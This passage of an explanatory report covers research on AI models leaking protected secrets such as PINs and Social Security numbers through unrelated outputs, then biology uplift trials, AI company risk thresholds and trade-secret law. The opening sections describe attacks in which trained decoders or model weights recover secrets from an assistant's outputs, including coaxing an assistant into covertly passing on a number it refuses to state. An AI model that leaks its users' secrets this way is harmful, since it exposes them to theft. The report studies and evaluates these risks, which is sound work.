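The two scores exaggerate the difference between the decoder and the judge. The decoder caught 63.8% of the facts that were present but also reported 31.9% of those that were absent, while the judge caught 8.2% and falsely reported 2.4%. When the decoder's cut-off was adjusted to match the judge's 2.4% false-alarm rate, it caught 14.0%, or 1.7 times as many as the judge. The judge also had the narrow task of looking for repetition. Holtzman's guesser had no special training either, but it did well because it was told to guess.

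Such a verdict gives limited information. Suppose an employer thinks there is an even chance that an employee has been reading about adoption. If the decoder says yes, the probability rises to two in three. If his initial estimate had been one in twenty, it would rise to just under one in ten. By the leakage formulas, the employer gains nothing unless the new probability changes a decision. He also has to think of the adoption books before he can test for them.

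All of these leaks were unintended, but Fairoze and colleagues showed that an attacker can get a personal assistant to covertly pass on a Social Security number, even when the assistant refuses a direct request for it.

### Why avoiding a secret can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues propose that the leaks come from suppression, a model's tendency to avoid the value it has to protect. For a secret of N digits, they measure it as:

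suppression = 1 − (share of the model's N-digit numbers that are the secret ÷ 10⁻ᴺ)

A score of 0 means the secret appears as often as chance predicts, and 1 means it never appears. Opus scored 0.63 for two-digit secrets, so it wrote the secret about 0.37% of the time instead of 1%. A number that is unusually rare across many lists is a good candidate for the secret. In one of Holtzman's results, absence is also a clue. When told to avoid all associations with its secret word, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but it set the story whose secret was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room.

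Several results support the explanation. When the context also held unprotected numbers of the same length, decoders recovered only the protected one. Models that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. But most of that correlation comes from the gap between models that leaked and those that did not, and Opus leaked more than GPT-5.4 despite suppressing less.

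The wording of the instruction had a large effect on some models. The decoder got 64.3% of Opus's digits right when the instruction was a long, formal confidentiality policy, but only 5.4%, which is below chance, when it was a one-line request to keep the number private. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally under every wording. The test used only ten secrets, and the researchers did not retrain the decoder for each instruction, so some of the drop may have occurred because the decoder had learned patterns that did not fit the instruction being tested.

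Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues found the opposite effect in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026). They put a four-digit PIN in the instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and asked it for ten random even numbers. Anyone with the weights can insert each possible PIN into the prompt and calculate how probable the observed list would be. From one list, this method picked the right condition out of four PINs and a version with no PIN 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% for chance. In a repeat with stricter instructions, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 60.0% with an instruction not to let the password affect the numbers, and to 44.0% with a warning of an audit for leaks.

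The two studies may have observed different habits. A given even number would appear in 0.2% of such lists by chance, but the exact PIN appeared in about 2%. Qwen therefore seems to have drifted towards its secret, and a firmer instruction would reduce that drift. Opus and GPT-5.4 were already avoiding theirs, so a firmer instruction increased the distortion. Holtzman's results also suggest this, since most of the models wrote towards the secret under one instruction and away from it under the other. If this is right, an instruction can't be relied on to stop the leak, because the model must neither favour nor avoid the secret, and the instruction that achieves this differs between models.

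Restricting the model's choices works better. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the lists were nearly identical whatever the PIN was, and accuracy in recovering the PIN fell to chance. Adding random noise to the model's choice of digits also sharply reduced recovery, in a trial with only six PINs. They mainly recommend keeping credentials out of the model's context whenever it writes to outsiders.

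### Different recipients of the same output

The result of a functional test on an output like this depends on who receives it. If a colleague receives the list of random numbers, no information passes to him, because the list doesn't let him do anything he couldn't do before. To a thief with a suitable decoder, the same list may be almost as useful as the PIN. The recipient can also be another AI model, since training on a model's outputs can transfer traits that no reader would notice in them.

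To recover the secret, the thief must know its length, because her decoder produces a fixed number of digits. The model's instructions must also specify the value to protect, since a general request to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid. Finally, she must know which model wrote the output and be able to query it freely, although decoders trained on one model worked to some extent on others.

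Placing a secret among other data can make it much harder to recover. When Fairoze and colleagues moved a two-digit secret from an explicit instruction to one line of a memory file with many other numbers, exact recovery fell from 38% to 3% for Opus and from 49% to 1%, the chance rate, for GPT-5.4. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, recovery stayed above 50%.

Attacks on short secrets cost little. Fairoze and colleagues estimate that collecting enough answers to train a two-digit decoder costs between $3 and $209 for the models that leak, and that the four-digit attack on Opus costs about $5,000. One decoder works against every user of the same model, so a criminal could spread the cost over many victims.

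The method of Bhardwaj and colleagues needs a different recipient, one who has the model's weights and a close approximation of its prompt. After removing any lists that contained the PIN or a close variant, they identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly from about 20 lists. For 36 of the 50, the PIN was among the top five candidates, so the leak is more useful to someone with five attempts than to someone with one. The method worked much less well when they calculated the probabilities with a different model.

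An evaluator has to specify the recipient's tools as well as her aims. A judge that only reads the output represents a casual recipient, so its verdict of "no leak" applies only to recipients of that kind. Worst-case formulas err the other way by counting any signal that a perfect reasoner could use. A trained decoder falls between the two, but it represents only the attackers that the evaluator has thought of.

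### Disclosed facts and inferred facts in privacy law

Privacy lawyers disagree over whether an output leaks personal data only when it discloses that data, or also when someone can infer a fact from it. *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics in the United States, argues for requiring disclosure. If a model writes that John Doe is a lawyer in Chicago, it may have combined a common name with a common profession and a big city. The brief argues that treating this sentence as a leaked record would punish a developer who never held any data about him. It would also discourage useful systems, since much of their purpose is to draw conclusions from incomplete information.

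ICLE finds support in American federal law, which mostly regulates particular organisations. The health privacy statute, HIPAA, covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and generally applies when they use or disclose identifiable patient information without permission. It does not normally cover a company that trains a general model. ICLE accepts that a paraphrase or translation can disclose personal information, but its evidence that leaks are rare comes mainly from counts of word-for-word copying, such as one study that confirmed 604 copied passages in over 600,000 outputs. Those counts leave out paraphrases and concern training data, so they are weak evidence about secrets in a model's context.

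The case for including inferences is that they often do a person the same harm as a direct statement. The cancer survivor whose insurance form mentioned hospital check-ups would pay the higher premium whether the insurer had read her diagnosis or worked it out. California's attorney general accepted a version of this argument in *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022), which concluded that a consumer's right to know what a business has collected about them extends to inferences the business has made. The inference must come from personal information, and the business must use it to build a profile of the consumer, according to WilmerHale's *California Office of the Attorney General Clarifies What Constitutes an Inference* (2022). This includes inferences from public records that the law otherwise exempts, according to National Law Review's *California Attorney General Clarifies Inferences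 Are Personal Information*. The opinion covers what businesses must show to consumers, but it doesn't settle whether an AI output that permits an inference is an unlawful disclosure.

Counting only stated facts would excuse the chatbot that filled in the insurance form, while counting every possible inference would restrict almost any true statement. European rules on anonymised data are meant to set a limit between these extremes. Anonymous data falls outside the EU's data protection regulation, so regulators have to decide when a dataset still reveals something about a person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published a draft for consultation in July 2026.

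Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data can be anonymous for one recipient and personal for another. The test is whether the recipient could identify someone by "means reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and available technology. For the data to count as anonymous, the chance of success must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero. A recipient who could easily hire someone with the skill to identify people counts as having the means. By the same reasoning, a recipient who could cheaply buy a decoder should count as having one. The EDPB also advises against assuming that a recipient has no motive, and recommends repeating the assessment as techniques improve.

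The EU is still debating how far the answer should depend on the recipient. The European Commission has proposed changing the legal definition of personal data, and IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus* describes the change as writing the recipient-based approach of the EU's highest court into the regulation. The EDPB and the EDPS (the data protection regulator for the EU's own institutions) objected in a joint statement (2026) that the proposal departs from the court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that in October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition in their negotiating position.

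The guidelines also contain a test for inferences, which a dataset fails if someone can draw a specific and meaningful inference from it. A specific inference concerns one identifiable person. A meaningful one could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data, and could not have come from general knowledge or facts about the wider population. The EDPB gives the example "Green is a popular colour". Someone might infer that Connor likes green, but the statement reveals nothing about Connor in particular, so it remains anonymous.

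When nobody can trace how an inference arose, the EDPB suggests making the dataset twice, once with the person's records and once without. An inference that works equally well both times comes from the wider population, while one that works only when the records are included relies on the person's own data. The comparison of patients inside and outside a medical model's training data used similar logic, as does the decoder experiment with stored facts.

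The productivity email would not be anonymous if it identified its sender, but the same test helps to decide whether it also reveals the adoption books. The decoder did better than chance at telling when that kind of fact was in the context, so its verdicts relied partly on the user's own data. An employer who suspected an adoption might treat the employee differently, which would make the inference meaningful. However, the EDPB also requires a technique to be precise and reliable enough for someone to single a person out and treat them differently. A verdict that is wrong one time in three, even when both answers are equally likely at the start, might not meet that standard.

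## Trials of what people can do with AI help in biology

European regulators judge anonymised data by what a recipient could find out from it. AI companies' safety policies on dangerous biology depend on what a person could do after using a model. The usual measure is uplift, the difference in task performance between people with AI help and comparable people without it.

Much of this knowledge has no restricted document to compare outputs with, so that kind of test would not work well here. Textbooks, journals and teaching videos describe methods for growing cells, copying DNA and producing viruses, and thousands of laboratories use these methods to develop vaccines and treatments.

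The purpose of a request is also hard to tell from its text. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help enhancing dangerous viruses in order to study them. Anthropic acknowledged that intent is difficult to determine, especially when sophisticated users hide their motives. A vaccine researcher and an attacker might receive the same answer, so the risk depends on how much the answer adds to what the attacker could already do.

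### How an uplift trial works

In the pricing example, the saving was the difference between one buyer's bills with and without an output. A person who has learned to grow cells can't learn it again from scratch, so a trial has to compare two groups:

uplift = share of the AI group that succeeds − share of the control group that succeeds

Researchers often also report the ratio of the two shares. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 volunteers around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques.

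An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 volunteers to the AI group and 76 to the control group. If volunteers had chosen their own group, the more technically minded might have picked AI and done better even if the AI didn't help. Before the assignment, everyone had taken the same four-hour course in using AI.

The control group had the ordinary internet, including search engines, scientific papers and YouTube. They could read discussion forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked email, messaging and every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally stop dangerous answers, so the filters could not hide the information the models could provide.

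Since researchers could not ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, Hong and colleagues chose five tasks that call for similar skills but use harmless materials: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. They kept the tasks biologically unrelated, so that no task used the products of the previous one. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

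The participants knew whether they had AI help, but the people scoring their work did not, which kept the scorers' expectations from influencing the results. Each participant submitted samples under a code, two couriers with no part in the scoring collected them, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before measuring them.

The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions, and participants could attempt a task as often as they liked. The time limit was the same for both groups, but it counted anyone who needed a ninth week as a failure. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, and registered their full analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. This prevented them from choosing the most striking of dozens of comparisons and presenting it as the main result.

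### What 153 novices achieved

The main outcome was success at all three central tasks, which were cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people in the AI group and five in the control group succeeded at all three. The table gives the share of each group that succeeded. The 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of values for the true ratio that fit the data.

| Outcome | AI group | Control group | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
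|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| DNA assembly | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Cell culture came closest to a clear benefit. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the control group, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers made several comparisons without correcting for their number, and leaving out people who dropped out weakens the protection that random assignment gives against other differences between the groups.

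Counting only finished tasks misses partial progress. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI help made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this model because few people finished the harder tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the outcomes they registered in advance.

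The AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used the models more did not do noticeably better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users became less confident that the models were helping them, while the control group became more confident that AI would have helped.

### What the null result excludes

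A null result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one, especially when few people succeed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12.0% and 27.0%. Only nine people completed the central tasks, so luck among a few participants could have changed the result. The researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

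Whether the trial rules out the expected uplift depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. The difference in the main outcome was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. That rules out the 21.6-point gain in the original plan and the 15-point gain that the forecasters expected. But the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62, so it includes both the planned ratio of 2.15 and the forecast ratio of 2.25. The planners and forecasters were clearly too optimistic about how many novices would succeed, though they may still have been right about the relative advantage of AI.

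A small difference can matter for public safety if many people try. If 1,000 novices attempted the same harmless sequence of tasks and 6.6% succeeded without AI, that would be 66 people. An increase of 6.9 percentage points would add another 69. The trial is therefore compatible with AI doubling the number of people who acquire these skills, but also with AI having no effect or reducing that number.

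The trial's result makes a very large effect unlikely. Active Site, which ran the trial, expresses only "some confidence" in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that there was no large effect. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The trial's intervals for the main outcome and for a typical task both exclude a fivefold uplift for mid-2025 models. However, nobody has measured the link between novices' laboratory results and outbreaks, which rests on the forecasters' judgement.

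The tasks were easier than a real project in some ways. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified the DNA assembly, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single piece of work. The trial may also have underestimated what AI can add. Participants could work on the tasks only during their four-hour sessions, and most were inexperienced at getting good answers from a model. For instance, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The trial also included no trained biologists, who could ask better questions and spot more mistakes in the answers.

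### Where the advice went wrong

Many readers took the result as evidence that novices fail because they lack manual skill. They reasoned that the models scored well on biology questions, so the participants must have received good advice that they could not carry out. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this assumption against the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They did the work for SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and the policy institute RAND.

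They concentrated on DNA assembly, in which participants first have to work out which pieces of DNA to use and which method will join them, a step that needs only a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that most failures happened at the laboratory bench.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, with the right ones somewhere among them. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what each person actually used in their last attempt:

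| Stage | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

More than half of these participants were therefore working from a plan that could not succeed, however skilled they were. The success rate at the bench was 12 out of 29 (41%), not the 12 out of 56 (21%) implied by the original count. The transcripts suggest that one reason for the unworkable plans was that the models often gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed this. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the control group, but both groups requested correct materials at similar rates.

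Rodriguez and colleagues then found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes and handled badly worded questions much better. The null result may therefore not hold for later models. Better advice would make little difference if poor lab skills were the only obstacle, but if a wrong plan stopped about half of the participants before they reached the bench, a better model could help people who are no more skilled.

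As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group. The estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench, and it covers only one of the three tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues expect greater uplift from 2026 models, but they compared the models' advice and did not give the newer models to new participants, so another trial is needed to confirm this.

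Their count also leaves out the control group, so it does not establish that bad advice made the AI group worse off than it would have been with the internet alone. That could have happened, since a novice who trusts a wrong plan can waste weeks on it. An uplift trial averages the good and bad effects of a model's advice, and that average can change with the next model even if people's skills do not.

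### How much hands-on skill matters

Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If making a weapon depends on it, a chatbot's text will be of limited use to a beginner. The trial offers some support for this view, because models that answered difficult questions correctly did little to help people in the lab, and participants valued videos more than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn techniques such as sterile working better from a demonstration than from text.

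Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, that “tacit knowledge” covers abilities of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks alone, and can learn to carry out a long procedure in the right order and recognise common failures in weeks to months. By their estimates, learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

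Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse does not require it. They point to good written resources and to procedures that tolerate a fair number of mistakes. As evidence that basic skills are attainable, they note that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that about 7,500 students, some still at school, enter an annual competition to engineer living organisms.

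Those numbers are less persuasive than they look, because most of these students have teachers, colleagues and equipment. The trial's control group is better evidence. Its members had no teacher, yet 55% learned to keep cells alive within eight weeks. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three central tasks, and 17 of the 29 who had a workable plan for DNA assembly still failed.

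Lack of hands-on skill and incorrect advice were therefore both obstacles, and the trial does not show which would matter more to a determined person. The participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory. Someone with a year could practise for far longer and would also have time to recover from bad advice.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concludes that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Its evidence consists of examples of guidance, which bear on what a model can explain but don't show what a user could carry out. The main disagreement is over whether the most dangerous outcomes require skills that take years to learn. Public trials with harmless tasks can measure how fast people learn basic techniques, but they can't establish which techniques would be enough for a weapon.

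### Cheaper tests and what they miss

An eight-week laboratory trial is expensive, and by the time Hong and colleagues published theirs, newer models had replaced most of the ones they had tested. Companies and governments therefore rely mainly on quicker tests. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Batalis, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes interpreting these tests by asking what the testers actually measured and which claims that supports.

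A set of exam questions is the cheapest test to run. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight such sets to novices with and without AI. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. By contrast, the pooled estimate in the laboratory trial was 1.42 and was compatible with no effect.

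A likely reason for the gap is that an exam question states the problem clearly and contains the information needed to solve it, while a novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it to the model, judge the reply, and act on it. Even on the question sets, novices with AI did worse than the models did alone, so they did not make full use of what the models could do. A missing baseline does not explain the gap, because both studies had a control group with internet access.

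Another substitute is to have people write a plan for a whole project and ask experts to score it. This can cover long, original work that no question set includes. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes extracts from the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's leading model, which describe a version of this method. Teams spent up to 16 hours on stand-in problems with the model's help, and graders scored their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, and 27 of 32 participants thought the task would have been impossible in the time without the model's help.

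Expert scores depend on how a plan reads, but a convincing plan can fail in the lab, and an experienced team might make a weak one work. The 15-day baseline is also a guess, because there was no control group to measure it. The laboratory trial is a reason to be cautious about such guesses, since its two groups came to opposite views of how useful AI was.

Testers can also give the model itself a task on a computer, with no human participant. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that require an AI agent to interpret raw laboratory data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. These tasks are closer to daily laboratory work than polished exam questions are, but they begin after someone has carried out the experiment and recorded the data.

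*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, tests whether coding agents can recreate a specialised biology model from the limited information that is public. Some developers of these models publish only part of their methods, either to protect their business or to limit misuse. An agent that succeeds has transferred the ability without access to the restricted source, much as the Livermore physicists did with their weapon design, and withholding the original would then offer little protection. The test covers only software, so a good score does not imply that a user could make anything with the rebuilt tool.

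OpenAI's latest tests likewise examine the model alone. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three of them:

- The model predicts whether experiments supported their hypotheses, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- It develops new computational methods in biology, which graders score for accuracy and originality.
- It plans and runs work on harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

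Using unpublished results guards well against memorisation, because the model can't have read the answers during training. But 21 results are too few for precise conclusions. A simulated laboratory also leaves out most of what went wrong for the novices in Boston, including poor technique and badly described problems. None of the three tests measures uplift directly, because none compares people who have the model with people who don't.

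### From test results to company thresholds

A company has to base its decision about releasing a model on this mixture of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds the company uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Both definitions refer to what a person could do with the model and don't mention any document.

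The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy has a similar structure. Its "High" level covers meaningful help for novices in making known threats, and its "Critical" level includes helping an expert develop a new one. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework refers to giving people with low or medium resources help that adds to expected harm on a severe scale. This includes consequences as well as ability, so applying it requires estimating how many people would try and how much damage they would do.

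No company can base its decision on a single score. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic used experts' attempts to draw out dangerous help, two uplift trials, and automated tests that were each matched to one of two thresholds. Staff then weighed the results together. In June, Anthropic judged that the more capable Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy.

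In September, Anthropic based its reasoning on what the models did badly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. These weaknesses limited its ability to stand in for scarce experts. The extracts that Mowshowitz quotes describe similar problems in Mythos 5.2, which cited barely relevant research and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic again concluded that the model was below CB-2.

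The thresholds affect who can use a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research must apply to use it. Setting a threshold too low would inconvenience many legitimate scientists, but setting it too high could give dangerous help to anyone with an account.

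Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these reports in detail, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2. But he objects that the scores rise a little with each model, and Anthropic then decides by feel whether they have risen enough. He wants the company to make clear what result would have triggered the threshold. He argues that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and he is not convinced that the current tests would reveal the change in advance.

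A low feasibility score reflects the users, tools and methods that the testers tried, which is a serious difficulty for an argument that rests on the model's weaknesses. A team with a better way of checking the model's ideas might avoid its errors of judgement without any change to the model. The teams in Anthropic's exercise also reported problems with the software around the model, which a later update could fix.

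One remedy is for a company to publish, before testing a model, the scores that would make it treat the model as CB-2. Hong and colleagues did something similar in the Boston trial, committing to a main outcome before they had any results. But models soon outgrow particular tests, and a model could stay below every published score and still be dangerous in a way the tests didn't cover. A company could deal with that by allowing its staff to override the scores only in the direction of more caution.

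Anthropic already treats its leading models as having reached CB-1, even though the only large laboratory trial found no significant uplift for novices. These positions are compatible because the trial tested models from mid-2025 and its results did not rule out a doubling of success rates. The later analysis also traced many of the failures to advice that newer models get right. If a company waited for a statistically significant laboratory result before adding safeguards, it would be basing them on the abilities of models it had already replaced.

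## Time and money saved: trade secrets and copied AI models

A company that obtains a rival's secret could often have worked it out for itself eventually, but the secret saves it time and money. An uplift trial that only counts how many people succeed would miss much of that gain. American courts have long had to measure it in trade secret cases, which they do by comparing what the company did with what it could have done honestly.

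### What makes information a trade secret

Under the federal statute, information counts as a trade secret only if it has value because competitors can't readily find it out and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. For the details, judges often consult the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), a summary of court decisions. The value need only be more than trivial, and the information can concern a single event, such as a secret bid. Knowledge that a manufacturing technique doesn't work can also qualify, so an AI system could pass on a trade secret just by advising an engineer against a certain method.

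Information counts as secret if an outsider would find it difficult or costly to get honestly. The secrecy doesn't have to be complete, so several companies can hold the same secret if each discovered it independently and kept it quiet. The manufacturer's pricing rule might not qualify if the company gives quotes to anyone who asks, because a rival could find the discount threshold with a few phone calls. If the company quotes only to customers who have promised confidentiality, the rule is probably a secret.

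According to the American Law Institute, a rival who steals a secret isn't excused just because someone could in theory have pieced it together from scattered publications. AI models may change which secrets this rule protects, because a model can sometimes collect in an afternoon what would have taken an analyst months. If courts treat using a model this way as ordinary research, some information will lose its protection even though no one leaked it.

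The outcome can depend on which side has the burden of proof. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies against XP Power and ordered a new trial. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* explains that the trial court had wrongly told the jury that XP had to prove that someone could have lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered the claimed secrets. An owner in that circuit can't rely on the accused company to establish the baseline.

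### Using part of a secret, or a changed version

A company is liable for using or disclosing a secret that it knows, or should know, came from a breach of confidence or from improper means, such as theft, fraud or bribing an employee. The American Law Institute defines "use" as almost any exploitation likely to harm the owner or enrich the user. Its examples include selling goods that embody the secret, manufacturing with it, finding customers with it, and relying on it to speed up research. A company therefore uses a secret if its engineers learn from it which experiments to skip, even if the secret appears nowhere in the product.

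Any substantial portion of the secret is enough to count as use. A modified version also counts if the result derives substantially from the original, although a court may award less money when the user's own improvements explain part of the profit. There is no use if the secret contributed so little that the product comes from other sources.

Even output A, the copy of the pricing memo with the wrong threshold, contains both true discount rates. A rival could use them to bid for very large orders, and a court might well call them a substantial portion of the secret.

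Liability also depends on what the recipient knew or should have known. Someone who learns the rule from a chatbot, with no reason to suspect that it is secret, isn't liable for using it until they find out. After that they are liable for further use, but if they have already invested in good faith, a court may let them continue for a payment. Deliberately avoiding the truth is not a safe defense, because the legal test is what a reasonable person would have realized or looked into.

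Scholars disagree about how similar a product has to be to the secret before its maker is liable. Under a narrow rule, a thief could escape liability by changing a few details, much as output B escapes a search for copied words. A broad rule makes this harder, but it can also catch people who turn a secret into something much better. Deepa Varadarajan (2014), in *Trade Secret Fair Use*, proposed a defense, modelled on fair use in copyright, for people who significantly improve on a secret. The usual rule accounts for improvement by reducing the payment, but a court can still order the improver to stop.

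A set of well-known parts can be a trade secret if outsiders don't know the combination. Suppose a manufacturing method combines ten published steps and a rival uses six of them. If six steps are a substantial portion, the rival may be liable even though all six are public. There are 210 ways to choose six steps from ten, so the owner effectively has 210 more secrets and can pick the one that matches the rival's product after seeing it. Tait Graves and Alexander Macgillivray criticised loose claims of this kind in *Combination Trade Secrets and the Logic of Intellectual Property* (2004).

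The objection is strong when the six steps are an obvious group, but weaker when nobody had thought of combining them. A fair compromise would be to make the owner prove that the six steps are themselves a valuable combination unknown to competitors. Existing rules already lean toward this requirement, because an owner has to define the secret clearly enough for a court to decide whether anyone took it.

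### What a rival achieved in ten weeks

Trade secret owners rarely have direct evidence of use, such as an email telling engineers to copy a stolen file. The American Law Institute accepts that a court may infer use if a company knew the secret and its product is substantially similar.

In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a federal court in California drew this inference partly from the speed of a rival's progress. WeRide, a self-driving car company, said its engineers had spent 18 months and more than $45 million on its software. Its director of hardware, Kun Huang, copied 1,192 files from a company laptop to a USB device and left on August 13, 2018. Ten weeks later he appeared at the rival's recruiting event, which included a short video of the rival's car driving with nobody in the driver's seat, stopping for pedestrians and changing lanes to pass slower vehicles.

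WeRide's expert, Professor Matthew Walter, said nobody could have developed these abilities independently in ten weeks, even with a fully equipped research team. He also noticed that the rival had put its radar at the front centre of the roof. Most designs put it on the bumper or the rear-view mirror, and the roof position had no particular advantage, but part of WeRide's software would work only with the radar there. The judge found that WeRide was likely to succeed against the rival and granted a preliminary injunction, an order to stop using the secrets until trial.

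The argument depends on an accurate baseline, and the rival disputed the ten-week figure. Its lawyers said work might have begun 19 weeks before the event, and Huang said he had joined an existing team. But neither gave evidence of when the work began or how many engineers were involved, although the rival must have known. The rival also pointed out that WeRide's website described driverless testing within weeks of WeRide's founding. WeRide answered that those tests were much simpler.

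The judge decided only what WeRide was likely to prove, and no trial tested the expert's estimate. Grimes (2020) recounts in *Evidence Spoliation by Autonomous Car Startup Results in Sanctions* that the rival kept deleting emails after the injunction, and that WeRide presented evidence that the rival had altered its source code. The court ordered default judgment against the defendants, and the case settled in May 2020.

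The judge also distinguished between the software and what it did. The defendants argued that other companies had written code with the same functions. The judge might have accepted this argument if WeRide had claimed the functions as its secrets, but WeRide claimed only its own code. The car's abilities were only evidence that the rival had used that code.

Other courts have relied on different signs. Beck Reed Riden, a Boston law firm, describes a case in which Autodesk alleged that a competitor's program had the same bugs as its own. Shared bugs are good evidence of where a program came from, even though they are worthless to customers, because independent programmers would be unlikely to make the same odd mistakes. In two other cases, the defendant had no experience in the field, or no ability to make such a product, until it got the owner's information. All three were early rulings that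 let the owner's case continue, so they show what is enough to start an investigation, not what is enough to win.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

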